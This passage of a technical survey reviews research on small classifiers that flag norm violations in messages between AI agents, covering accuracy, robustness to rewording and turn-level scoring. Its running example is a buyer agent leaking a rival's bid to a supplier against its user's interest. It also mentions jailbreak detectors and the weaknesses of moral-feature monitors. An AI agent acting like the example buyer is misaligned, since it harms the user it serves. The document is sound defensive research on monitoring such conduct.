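ClarityEthic's better verdicts should therefore be credited to the extra training formats, not to contrastive training. The scorer judged 83.8% of single actions from Moral Stories correctly, against 80.6% for a T5-large trained only on actions and labels, a difference of 64 of the 2,000 test actions. On the deontology, justice and virtue subsets of ETHICS, accuracy rose from 70.5% to 76.1%. When the scorer trained with only norms or only rationales as additional inputs, it reached about 82% on Moral Stories, and with both it reached 83.8%. The figures are averages over five runs. The plain T5-large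 varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so a comparison of single runs could easily miss the difference.

Contrastive training seems to improve the explanation. In one test item, Jack sees a burning house and calls 911. The full system produced the norm "It's good to call the police if someone is in danger". Without the contrastive loss, it produced "It's good to help out your neighbors", which is true but vaguer. Human judges rated the relevance of the full system's norms at 2.28 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 1.79 for a plain T5-large, although the judges agreed only slightly (a kappa of 0.17).

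When Sun and colleagues fed the more relevant generated norms back into the scorer, its accuracy fell below the plain model's, to 82.7% on Moral Stories and 65.9% on ETHICS. They suspect that the scorer had overfitted to particular wordings. The design may also have lowered accuracy, because the generators always write one norm in favour of the action and one against it, so the scorer always receives an argument for the wrong verdict. The ETHICS norms were also little more than one-line definitions, such as "giving people what they are due". The year before, *ClarityEthic* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2024) had used generated norms more sparingly. Its classifier first judged the action alone and used the norms only if its confidence fell below a set level. It reached 84.5% accuracy on Moral Stories.

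### Distilling a large model's reasoning

In distillation, a small model (the student) trains on the outputs of a large one (the teacher). The outputs may be only labels, but *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025) also trains the student on the teacher's written reasoning.

Prompting experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues show why a small model might need to learn from larger ones. They asked 12 models to judge difficult deontology items from ETHICS, once with a label only and once after reasoning from first principles, which means starting from basic truths about the situation and deriving the verdict. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters improved from 53.8% to 66.8%, but Llama 3.2 with 3 billion went from 51.3% to only 53.7%, barely better than guessing. With the same instructions, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters scored 75.4% and Mistral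 Large with 123 billion scored 76.4%. They made these two the teachers and the 3-billion-parameter Llama the student.

The teachers wrote out their reasoning and a verdict for each training item, and the researchers filtered the results for quality. The student then trained on 18,164 items from ETHICS, 882 from UniMoral, a collection of realistic moral dilemmas, and 40,000 from Value Kaleidoscope, in which the model decides whether a value such as the right to work supports or opposes an action. The loss has two parts:

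loss = −Σ log p(next token of the teacher's text) + 0.5 × inconsistency

The first part is cross-entropy again, now summed over every token in the teacher's answer. The second part penalises reasoning that differs in meaning from the teacher's. A separate model that estimates whether one text follows from another can measure this difference.

The verdict has little influence on the first part of the loss. If an answer has 200 tokens and the verdict is the last, the verdict contributes one of 200 terms. A student can lower its loss considerably by imitating the teacher's wording while still getting the verdict wrong. An engineer who cares mainly about the verdict could give that token a larger weight.

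Chakraborty and colleagues report that distillation improved accuracy on all three datasets, with the largest gains for first-principles reasoning, and closed much of the gap to the teachers. They show these gains in a bar chart without exact values. The chart compares the distilled student with the same model before any fine-tuning, so the effect of the reasoning can't be separated from the effect of training on thousands of similar items. Labels alone may account for a good part of the gain. Sun and colleagues trained a plain T5-large, about a quarter of the student's size, that reached 68.5% on deontology items, though on a smaller and possibly easier sample. A student can also learn its teacher's errors, and both teachers misjudged about a quarter of the difficult items.

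### Writing out the steps before the verdict

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models*, prescribe the steps of the reasoning in advance. In linguistics, pragmatic inference means working out what a speaker implies without saying it. Liu and colleagues break the process down into questions that the model answers in order, with the verdict last. For turn 2 of the packaging dialogue, the answers might look like this:

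| Step | Answer |
|---|---|
| Action: what does the message do or propose? | It tells the supplier agent what the rival bid. |
| Consequence: what follows from that? | The supplier can raise its price and still win, so the user pays more. |
| Moral foundation: which basic value is at stake, and does the action uphold or violate it? | Loyalty, which the buyer agent violates by working against the user who hired it. |
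| Sentiment: what attitude does the message take to the consequence? | Neutral; it presents the disclosure as routine. |
| Verdict | Violation |

The foundations come from a theory in moral psychology that traces moral judgements to six concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. A rule about sealed bids fits them only loosely. An operator would probably replace this step with a question about the written norm, but Liu and colleagues tested only the moral foundations.

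The training examples came from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of chatbot replies to questions from Reddit. Only the 26% of samples on which all annotators agreed were kept. The task is to decide whether a reply is acceptable, unacceptable or neither. The language model DeepSeek was right in just 46.6% of cases when asked directly, so to create the training texts, it was given the correct verdict and asked to explain each step that led there. The small models learned from explanations that fitted a known answer, which helps explain how they could outperform DeepSeek.

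After this training, Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion) scored between 69% and 77%. The same models scored between 63% and 67% when trained on DeepSeek's ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which had no prescribed questions. In some runs, Liu and colleagues supplied the correct moral foundations, which a filter would not have. When the models had to infer the foundations themselves, they still scored 6 to 12 points higher than they did with ordinary reasoning.

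The study also reports much larger gains over models trained to give the label directly, but these gains are hard to trust. Some of the direct models scored far below the 33% expected from guessing, and one scored 8%. A model trained on thousands of labelled examples shouldn't do worse than chance, so a fault in the training or in how the researchers extracted the answers seems more likely than a real inability. The comparison with ordinary reasoning is more trustworthy.

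Training on more than 5,000 examples made little difference. The smallest Llama scored 70.6% with 5,000 examples and 70.4% with all 23,500, so an engineer trying the method can start with a modest dataset.

Liu and colleagues did not remove the steps one at a time, so it is less clear which are necessary. The choice of foundation may matter less than the theory suggests. Supplying the correct foundations did not consistently improve the verdicts, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama did better without them. In the follow-up study *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the foundations that a model of this size had predicted with the correct ones. The model's score on moral judgements rose only from 65.6% to 67.6%. They take the rise as evidence that the verdict depends on the foundations, but the dependence seems weak.

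### Running time

A decoder reads all its parameters from memory for every token it writes. For a model with 3 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is 6 gigabytes per token, which takes about 3 milliseconds on a GPU that reads 2,000 gigabytes per second. A one-word label therefore adds almost nothing to the time needed to process a message, while a 250-token explanation adds about three quarters of a second. Processing many messages together uses the GPU more efficiently, but writing the explanation still delays each result.

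By this measure, the ClarityEthic scorer does best. It uses rationales and norms only in training, so its gain of 3 to 6 points requires no extra computation when the filter runs. A full explanation requires generating four more texts, a rationale and a norm for each side, but the operator can limit these to flagged messages. The 2024 version requires more computation because its verdicts sometimes depend on the generated norms. If the classifier's result is uncertain for one message in ten, the system has to generate norms for those messages before it can label them.

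The student model distilled by Chakraborty and colleagues needs more compute than a classifier that returns only a label, because it writes out its reasoning for every message. The experiments allowed up to 2,048 tokens. Pragmatic inference also needs more compute than such a classifier, since the model gives its verdict after all the other answers. Chakraborty and colleagues say their distillation adds no compute at inference, which is true in comparison with the same small model prompted to reason. The student also needs much less compute than its teachers.

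Chen and colleagues tried to shorten the process by matching the amount of reasoning to the text. In their short check, the model looks only for explicit signs of trouble, such as insults or threats, while their long chain resembles the steps above. They mostly measured how well models rewrote bad replies, so the results bear only indirectly on classification. For openly toxic replies, the short check worked slightly better. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, rewrites by the 3-billion-parameter Llama averaged 0.037 with the short check and 0.045 with the long chain. For harmful replies that people had obtained by tricking a model past its safety training, the same Llama produced a harmless rewrite in 71.4% of cases with the short check, 88.3% with the long chain and 90.5% with both. Chen and colleagues also used different training datasets for the two methods, which may explain part of the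 difference.

Running the long chain only on some messages saves time. Low confidence in a label-only classifier, which the 2024 version of ClarityEthic uses, is a better trigger for the long chain than a positive result from the short check. In the packaging dialogue, the short check would flag a threat, which hardly needs the long chain, but would miss "you have about 200 euros of room before anyone undercuts you" because none of its words is suspicious. The confidence trigger works better only if the classifier is unsure about such hints rather than confidently wrong.

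## Accuracy on single actions, and how much of it survives rewording

Fine-tuned small models often judge single posts and comments better than much larger models that receive only a prompt. Their lead shrinks or disappears on text from sources other than the training data's. Changing a few words can also make a classifier fail, even one that is nearly perfect on its own test set. Messages between agents resemble none of the existing training sets, so these weaknesses matter at least as much as the high scores when a classifier is used as a filter.

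### Moral content in tweets and Reddit comments

*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) compared a small encoder with five commercial models on a task related to norm classification. The models read a tweet or a Reddit comment and decided which of five moral foundations, such as care or loyalty, it expressed. A post can express a foundation without violating a norm, as when a call to stand with the troops counts as loyalty. The task therefore tests whether a model recognises which moral concern a text raises, which is only part of judging whether somebody broke a rule.

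The small model was DeBERTa-v3-base, which has fewer than 200 million parameters. It was trained on four fifths of each collection (about 35,000 tweets and 18,000 comments) and tested on the rest. The large models were Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, released between mid-2024 and May 2025. For loyalty in tweets, DeBERTa found 73% of the positive cases and Claude Sonnet 4 found 32%, with similar precision (67% and 63%).

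The researchers also trained DeBERTa on one collection and tested it on the other. Averaging the F1 scores for the five foundations gives these results:

| Model | Tweets | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on the same collection | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on the other collection | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Best prompted model (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | 0.59 | 0.47 |

Nearly all of DeBERTa's lead depends on training on posts from the collection it is tested on. The second row is the relevant one for an operator without labelled agent messages, and there a small model roughly matches a large one. The small model is still useful because it costs much less to run.

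The researchers labelled a post positive if even one annotator saw the foundation in it. This also favoured DeBERTa, which could learn that generous standard from thousands of labels, while the large models had only the prompt. DeBERTa also had an adjustable threshold. Its published recall (74%) and miss rate (17%) for authority in tweets would add up to 100% at a single threshold, so they must come from different ones. If the researchers chose the threshold for the F1 scores using the test data, those scores are a little too high.

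In a second study, *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) changed the labelling rule. They estimated the true label of each post statistically, giving more weight to annotators who seemed reliable. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 20% of the loyalty tweets, compared with 68% in the first study, while its false-positive rate rose from 8% to 19%. By this estimate, human annotators missed 53% of positive cases on average and the large models missed 19%. Much of the "moral gap" therefore seems to come from the labelling rule. The second study has its own bias, because it treated each language model as an extra annotator whose answers could influence the labels used to grade it. The study also left out fine-tuned models, so we can't tell whether DeBERTa would still have done best.

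### An 8-billion-parameter classifier on unfamiliar text

Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, repeated the comparison with a larger model, CHARM, which is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fine-tuned with LoRA on tweets, Reddit comments and news. They compared it with Mformer, an older group of fine-tuned RoBERTa encoders, and with MoVa, a method of prompting GPT-4o-mini. The scores below are AUC values. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike F1, it doesn't depend on a threshold.

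| Text | CHARM | Mformer | MoVa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sources in CHARM's training data* | | | |
| Tweets | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Reddit comments | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| News | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| *Unfamiliar sources* | | | |
| Debate arguments | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Rules from Social Chemistry 101 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Rules from the Moral Integrity Corpus | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Scenarios of moral violations | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
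| Brazilian Instagram comments | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

CHARM scores at least 0.10 higher than MoVa on each of the three familiar sources. On the five unfamiliar ones, it is ahead on two, tied on one and behind on two. It trails by the most on 132 short scenarios from psychology research, each of which describes somebody violating a moral foundation. These scenarios are the closest in the table to what a norm classifier has to judge, and the prompted model handles them best. However, the set is small, and because it dates from 2015, GPT-4o-mini may have seen it in training.

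The large models in these comparisons are old. GPT-4o-mini is from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4 is from May 2025. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) compares DeBERTa with prompted and fine-tuned decoders on a similar task, but only with decoders that run on a single 8 GB graphics card. Newer large models appear in tests of moral judgement, such as *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which evaluates 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. No published study seems to compare a fine-tuned small model with the leading models of 2026 on this kind of task. The small models' advantage on familiar text may have shrunk since these studies.

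### Comments that moderators removed

The comments that Reddit moderators remove are closer to norm violations, because moderators remove comments for breaking their community's rules. In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) collected 150,000 comments, 10,000 from each of 15 popular communities, half of which moderators had removed. For each community, they fine-tuned three decoders with LoRA on 8,000 comments: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and Mistral NeMo (12 billion). The input was the comment, the comment before it and the community's rules. Three models released in 2024, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Command R+ (104 billion parameters), received the same information in a prompt.

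Mistral NeMo matched the moderators' decisions on 77.9% of the test comments, and GPT-4o on 65.8%. The difference came mostly from missed violations, since Mistral NeMo flagged 78% of the removed comments and GPT-4o flagged 45%. Command R+ had the highest precision, at 85.5%, about 8 points above the best small model.

These figures come from test sets in which half of the comments are violations. Zhan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 5% of comments in popular communities are antisocial. The averages above imply that Mistral NeMo wrongly flags about 22% of acceptable comments and GPT-4o about 13%. If 5% of comments were violations, only about 16% of Mistral NeMo's flags and 15% of GPT-4o's would be correct, though Mistral NeMo would find far more of the violations. Zhan and colleagues also tested violation rates of 1%, 5% and 10% in two communities, the ones where the small models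 had done best and worst. Mistral NeMo's average AUC was about 0.79 and GPT-4o's about 0.69 at all three rates.

One objection is that the study compares fine-tuning with prompting more than small models with large ones. Mistral NeMo was fine-tuned on 8,000 labelled comments from the community, while the large models were only prompted, GPT-4o with at most four examples. Adding two or four examples improved GPT-4o's accuracy by less than 4 points, and sometimes lowered it. On the moral-foundation task, however, Fu and Rizoiu also report results for a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. It did no better than CHARM on four of the five unfamiliar sources, though it did better on the violation scenarios. Size may therefore matter little once both models are fine-tuned, at least on this task.

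The small models also lost much of their advantage when tested on a different community from the one they were trained on. In the three target communities that Zhan and colleagues examined closely, models trained on another community averaged between 58% and 69% accuracy, close to GPT-4o's overall average of 65.8%.

The owner of a small model decides when it changes, an advantage these accuracy figures don't capture. GPT-4o's recall on this task fell from 56% to 45% between its May and August 2024 releases, so a company that relied on it would have started missing more violations without changing its own system.

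The errors give some idea of what the small models had learned. In r/changemyview, a community for debating opinions, they reached about 91% accuracy but tended to flag short, harmless comments. They flagged "Very succinctly stated", a reply to a long comment, while all three large models correctly allowed it. They also wrongly flagged some comments with links and some short replies to a specific point in the previous comment. They missed violations that the large models caught in comments about wars, political controversies and gender. Some apparent errors were probably the moderators' own. The small models flagged several comments that contained little more than a "delta", the community's token for a changed mind, and moderators had removed nearly identical comments in the training data.

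These errors suggest that the small models relied partly on what removed comments usually look like. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) repeats a similar concern from earlier research, that high-scoring moderation models may be reacting to features unrelated to the rule, such as mentions of ethnic groups. A test set from the same source as the training data can't reveal this, because the misleading features predict the labels there too.

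### Edits that should reverse the verdict

Contrast sets can reveal it, because they change the correct answer while leaving most of the text as it was. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, edited items from the first 333 rows of Moral Stories, the collection in which each story has a norm, a situation and two possible actions. The classifier was a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small encoder, and it replicated a model for which Emelin and colleagues had reported 99.8% accuracy. On the unedited test items the replica scored 99.6%. The edits had very different effects:

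| Edit | Items | Correct label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names or genders swapped | 324 | Unchanged | 100% |
| Norm replaced with a misleading one | 180 | Unchanged | 98.3% |
| False verdict added ("behaves morally by …") | 227 | Unchanged | 77.1% |
| Loaded wording that implies a false verdict | 101 | Unchanged | 59.4% |
| Facts of the story changed | 188 | Reversed | 51.6% |

(Fitzgerald's abstract gives 98.8% for the misleading norms, but the detailed results give 98.3%.)

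The changes to the facts were often only three to five words long. In one story, a child gives her classmates cigarettes, and in the edited version they are candy cigarettes, so the norm against pressuring people to start smoking no longer applies. The accuracy of 51.6% is near chance, but the edits reversed every label in this group, so a classifier that ignored them would have got almost everything wrong. This one changed its verdict in about half of the cases where it should have, but in only 6 of 23 when the edit replaced an object, as with the cigarettes.

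Fitzgerald treats the steady verdicts under misleading norms as a strength, reasoning that a wrong norm shouldn't change what is right. In a filter meant to apply whatever norm it is given, they would be a failure. One edit replaced "It's rude to wake people up" with "It's rude to let people sleep in too late". Under the second rule, waking somebody is no longer a violation, so a classifier that applied the rule would change its answer. A company that switched from sealed to open bids would want its filter's verdicts to change in the same way.

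Both results suggest that the classifier relies more on an action's wording than on its fit with the norm or the situation. A classifier that compared the action with the norm should have changed many verdicts when the norm changed, and one that compared it with the situation should have responded to most of the changed facts. The design of Moral Stories makes relying on wording easy to learn. The good and bad actions in each story share the same norm and situation, so the context alone never predicts the label, but the wording of the action often does. Fitzgerald reports that Emelin and colleagues' classifier was right 84% of the time when it received only the action.

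The classifier may instead have relied on the consequence of the action, which was also in its input and in Moral Stories nearly gives away the label. A classifier that reads the consequence can ignore the norm and lose almost no accuracy, whatever it has learned about actions. The edited facts don't show which explanation is right, because in some stories Fitzgerald rewrote the consequence to match the new label, which makes the item easier, and in others the old consequence stayed and pointed to the wrong answer. A fairer test for a filter would use a classifier that was never given the consequences. Fitzgerald did not test such a classifier, but it might rely more on the norm, since adding the norm to the action raised accuracy from 84% to 92% in the original study.

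Some of the new labels are also debatable. In one story, George calls an ambulance for a small cut from a nail, which is irresponsible under the norm. Fitzgerald made the nail rusty and relabelled the call as moral, but a rusty nail is a reason to see a doctor soon, not to call an ambulance for a cut that hardly bleeds. Fitzgerald both wrote the edits and chose the labels, and a second reviewer might have removed several such items. Even so, doubtful labels can hardly account for a fall of 48 points.

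The edits that add a verdict are the most worrying for agent messages, because agents often describe their own actions. The classifier was wrong on 23% of the items that contained a false verdict, such as one in which Sam "behaves morally" by shooting a man over a parking space. If the buyer agent in the packaging example writes "in the interest of fairness, I can tell you that the rival bid 4,200 euros", it adds a favourable verdict to the disclosure.

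### Why more examples may not help

Collecting more training examples, the usual response to a weak classifier, may do little to improve moral classification. In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT to identify the moral foundation behind situations and rules of thumb from Social Chemistry 101 and the Moral Integrity Corpus. For comparison, they also fine-tuned it to tell positive from negative film reviews. On the moral tasks, BERT soon labelled almost all of its training examples correctly but did much worse on new ones, a far larger gap than for the reviews. Adding training examples steadily improved accuracy on new reviews, but it made no difference for Social Chemistry 101 and very little for the Moral Integrity Corpus.

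Liu and colleagues attribute this to the way language models represent text. Models learn from which words occur together, so texts on similar subjects get similar representations. But texts in the same moral category are often about different subjects. "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" are both labelled authority, though they have different topics and hardly any words in common. A model can memorise both without learning anything that would help it classify a third case. Film reviews are easier because words like "dull" mean much the same in any review. The researchers conclude that a fine-tuned model will usually get a new moral case right only if it has learned from a very similar one.

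If they are right, a classifier trained on examples about funerals and elevators will have learned little that helps it judge one agent leaking a bid to another. But disagreement between annotators could explain their results more simply. Annotators often disagree about moral foundations, and no amount of training lets a model predict which way a disputed label went. In the news texts that Skorski and Landowska analysed, the agreement scores imply that two annotators gave the same answer only about 67% to 72% of the time. Liu and colleagues used other datasets, but similar disagreement there would also stop accuracy from rising. Annotators may disagree less about whether an act violates a stated rule than about which foundation it involves, so a norm classifier's accuracy might plateau at a higher level.

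### Large models and changes of perspective

Large prompted models are sensitive to wording too, though researchers have tested them differently. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 disputes from the Reddit forum where readers vote on who was in the wrong. They had another model rewrite each dispute in several ways without changing the underlying conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters then assigned blame, choosing among five verdicts such as "self at fault" and "no one at fault". The study included no fine-tuned small models.

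Minor edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. That is hardly more than noise, since 4% to 13% of verdicts changed when the models judged the same text again. Rewriting the story from another point of view, for instance in the third person, altered 24.3%. Most of the changes were in ambiguous disputes, especially those in which the model had originally blamed nobody. A changed verdict could also be a shift from blaming one person to blaming everyone, rather than from blame to innocence.

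These edits don't change the right answer, whereas Fitzgerald's changes to the facts reverse it, so the two failure rates aren't comparable. A model can fail by reacting to a change that doesn't matter or by overlooking one that does. Both failures could affect an agent filter, because the same disclosure may reach it as a first-person message, a third-person summary or a line in a log.

The structure of the prompt mattered even more than the point of view. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied the order of verdict and explanation or the position of the instructions, the structured prompts agreed in only 67.6% of cases. A fine-tuned classifier avoids part of this problem because it always receives the same format. Among prompted models, size seems to help. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of Reddit moderation, tried 11 prompt templates on four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and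 found that the choice of template affected the larger models less. An operator who prompts a small model without fine-tuning it should expect the wording of the prompt to matter a good deal.

### Moral content and the word "morally"

Tests like these show when a verdict changes, but not which parts of the model produce it. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, examined the internals of 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. An engineer building a norm classifier would fine-tune a model like these, but the researchers studied them without that fine-tuning.

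The study used pairs of short phrases written to differ in one to three tokens, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. In the moral pairs, the difference concerns things like harm, honesty or fairness. In other pairs it concerns prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence, and in a control group it doesn't concern anyone's conduct. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 passed. Each phrase appeared once before "is morally" and once before "is" alone, to separate the effect of the content from that of the word "morally".

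They then traced the verdict through the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They copied a head's output from one version of a pair into the other and measured how much the model's answer changed. The heads that mattered most for moral verdicts were just as important for the other standards. With "morally" in the prompt, these heads' share of the total effect was the same for both kinds of pair. Without the word, their share was about 10% smaller for the other standards' moral counterparts. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, disabling these heads removed 37% to 39% of the difference between the model's answers to acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

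So the models use largely the same components to judge a theft, a rude remark and a risky shortcut, and these components work without the word "morally". The researchers also looked for features, which are recurring patterns in a model's internal activity, that separate moral from neutral prompts. The features they found responded mostly to the word "morally" and much less to the phrase's content. A lightweight monitor built on such a "moral feature" might detect only that word, which agents seldom use when they break a rule.

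Liga and colleagues did not test norm classifiers, but their results suggest that if a small model starts out with a general sense of good and bad conduct, fine-tuning has to teach it which kinds of bad conduct count as violations. A poorly trained classifier might flag a supplier agent for making a foolish offer, even though the agent has broken no norm. The models do contain the information needed to distinguish the two. When the prompt asked what a phrase was a matter of, they preferred the annotators' category in 81% to 92% of cases. But this information had little influence on the verdict. Removing it weakened moral preferences by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models in which the researchers tried this.

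### Contrast pairs and other remedies

Fitzgerald suggests retraining the classifier on edited stories, especially those with changed objects and wording, but did not try it. The proposal makes sense if the dataset's design caused the problem. Within each story only the action varies, and a classifier that has to apply norms also needs examples in which the action stays the same and something else changes:

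| Norm in force | Recipient | Message | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not disclose a rival's bid to other suppliers | Supplier agent | "They bid 4,200 euros." | Violation |
| Do not disclose a rival's bid to other suppliers | The user | "They bid 4,200 euros." | No violation |
| All bids are open to all suppliers | Supplier agent | "They bid 4,200 euros." | No violation |

A model that uses only the message will give all three rows the same label and get at least one wrong, so training on such groups penalises that shortcut. But the model may instead learn the habits of whoever wrote the edits. If every harmless version mentions the user, for example, it may learn to treat the word "user" as evidence that there was no violation. A convincing test would therefore use edits by different people about norms absent from training.

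Researchers have tested other remedies, though not on edits that reverse the label. Fu and Rizoiu trained CHARM partly on tweets in which people had marked the words that justified the label, so that the model would base its decisions on those words. They also gave it scores from a dictionary of terms about cooperation, such as reciprocity and respect for property. Without the dictionary scores, its F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.50 on the violation scenarios and from 0.54 to 0.43 on the debate arguments. This is fairly good evidence that extra guidance can help a small model with unfamiliar text. We don't know whether CHARM would notice that the cigarettes were candy, and a dictionary that scores individual words seems unlikely to help.

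In a study by Liu and colleagues, fine-tuned versions of Mistral (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) named the moral foundation before giving a judgement. With Mistral, this doubled the word overlap between the model's judgements and the reference answers for Social Chemistry 101, from 0.23 to 0.46. Word overlap is a crude measure of whether a judgement is right. The researchers argue that the improved model still depends on having seen similar cases.

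Fitzgerald did not test the remaining proposals either. One is to store each norm as a table with separate entries for the setting, the roles and the exceptions, instead of as a single sentence. Another is to have the system ask for missing facts before it decides. ClarifyDelphi, a model that other researchers built to work with Delphi, already does this, and Fitzgerald calls its success promising but gives no figures. A third is to screen out descriptions that already state a verdict. The table would suit software agents better than everyday life, since an operator already knows which agent has which role. But if a classifier ignores a norm written as a sentence, it may also ignore that norm in a table. An operator can check whether the classifier uses the norm by running a few hundred messages through it twice, the second time with a norm that reverses the correct answer, and counting how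 many verdicts change.

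## Finding the violating turn in a conversation

To apply a classifier of single actions to a dialogue, an engineer has to decide how many earlier turns to include in the input, how to mark the speakers, and whether to label each turn, each speaker or the whole exchange. The engineer may also have to combine the scores for many turns into one verdict. These choices can matter as much as the model, because errors that are rare on single turns accumulate over a long conversation.

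### How many earlier turns to include

In turn 2 of the packaging dialogue, "They bid 4,200 euros" is a disclosure only if "they" are the rival supplier, and the model can learn this only from turn 1. Early work on this problem came from research on online moderation. In *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021) built models that classify a comment using the surrounding conversation and the norms of its community. For *Analyzing Norm Violations in Live-Stream Chat* (2023), annotators labelled 4,583 comments that moderators on the streaming site Twitch had acted on. The labelling had three stages, to show how the chat history, the video and outside knowledge affected the labels.

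The easiest way to supply context is to cut the conversation into blocks. *NORMSAGE* (Fung et al., 2022) cuts television dialogue and other conversations into blocks of five lines. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) uses 50 lines, which is long enough to show how an exchange develops but short enough to limit language models' known tendency to overlook the middle of a long input. The drawback is that a block boundary can separate a supplier agent's question from the buyer agent's answer.

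With a sliding window, the model reads each new turn together with a fixed number of turns before it. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) applies such a window to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. A horizontal line marks the boundary between turns, and the conversation's score is the highest score of any of its windows. According to the paper, the main risk of a larger window is that it mixes harmless turns into the text.

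Even so, more context can help considerably. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested a detector that flags a conversation if it flags any user turn. When the detector read each turn alone, it flagged 51% of the harmless conversations and missed 6% of the harmful ones. When it also read the user's earlier turns, these rates fell to 22% and 4%. A second classifier flagged every conversation with or without the earlier turns, so context doesn't help a detector whose threshold is far too low.

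There is less evidence on how many earlier turns a model needs to judge norm violations. In the ReNoVi study of Chinese social norms, Zhan and colleagues gave a model the two previous utterances when it rated how serious a violation was. They did not vary the number, so the study doesn't show whether two are enough. The right number also depends on the norm. One earlier turn is enough to understand the disclosure in turn 2, but a duty to report a price change can remain open for much longer.

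### Marking who said what

A norm often applies to only one role, so the classifier needs each speaker's identity. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a common format for agent logs, in which each line gives the step number, the agent's name and its message. The software that delivers agents' messages already has this information, but getting it from spoken conversation takes more effort. *SADAS* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2024), an assistant for conversations between people with different languages and cultures, has each speaker hold down a separate button while talking. An agent log should also record the recipient, because a buyer agent may be allowed to tell the user things it must not tell the supplier.

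Fung and colleagues tested whether a model judges conversations against norms more accurately when asked about one speaker. They paired conversation excerpts with norms to make 100 items, and the model had to decide whether each excerpt followed the norm, broke it or was unrelated to it. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, answered 68% correctly when asked about the conversation as a whole and 80% when asked about a named speaker. Much of the gain is probably because the general question has no good answer when one person breaks a norm and another objects. But the difference is only 12 answers, so its true size is uncertain.

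The smaller models did much worse. Three of them were trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text supports or contradicts another, and scored 32% to 33%, about the same as guessing. A BART-large model that Fung and colleagues trained on GPT-3's outputs reached 59%.

For the inference models, singling out a speaker meant deleting everyone else's lines. This didn't help them decide whether a norm was relevant, perhaps because isolated lines differed too much from their training data. GPT-3 still received the whole excerpt, and only the question changed. An engineer should therefore keep the other speakers in the input and name the one to be judged. Without the supplier agent's question, for example, the buyer agent's answer would not be recognizable as a disclosure.

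### A label for the turn, the speaker or the dialogue

A filter that blocks messages needs a label for each turn. An operator deciding which agent to suspend needs one for each speaker, and an auditor sampling old records may need only one for each dialogue. Turn labels are the hardest to get right, and a model that is good at naming the violator can still block the wrong message. For teams of agents that fail at a task, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes step accuracy (how often a model finds the message containing the decisive mistake) from agent accuracy (how often it names the right agent, even at the wrong message). With two agents and 30 messages, guessing would give an agent accuracy of about 50% and a step accuracy of about 3%.

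The NormHint study by Wu and Goldwasser trains a model to produce all of these labels at once. The model reads a complete conversation and lists the violations in the same format as the dataset's annotations. This takes one pass per dialogue instead of one per turn, but the model lists the violations only after the conversation has ended. To use the model as a live filter, an operator would have to rerun it after every message.

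### From turn scores to one verdict

If the classifier scores turns and the operator wants a verdict on the dialogue, the simplest rule is to flag the dialogue when any turn raises an alarm. Suppose that the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless turns and that its errors are independent. It then passes a harmless turn with probability 0.98, and all 30 turns of a harmless dialogue with probability 0.98³⁰ = 0.55. It flags the other 45% of such dialogues at least once. For a false-positive rate *p* and *n* turns, the share is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

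| False-positive rate per turn | 5 turns | 10 turns | 30 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 3% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 45% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 96% |

To limit false alarms to 2% of 30-turn dialogues, a filter would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.07% per turn. Checking each norm separately makes this harder. With 20 norms in force, a 30-turn dialogue requires 600 checks, and at a 2% false-alarm rate per check, at least one false alarm is almost certain.

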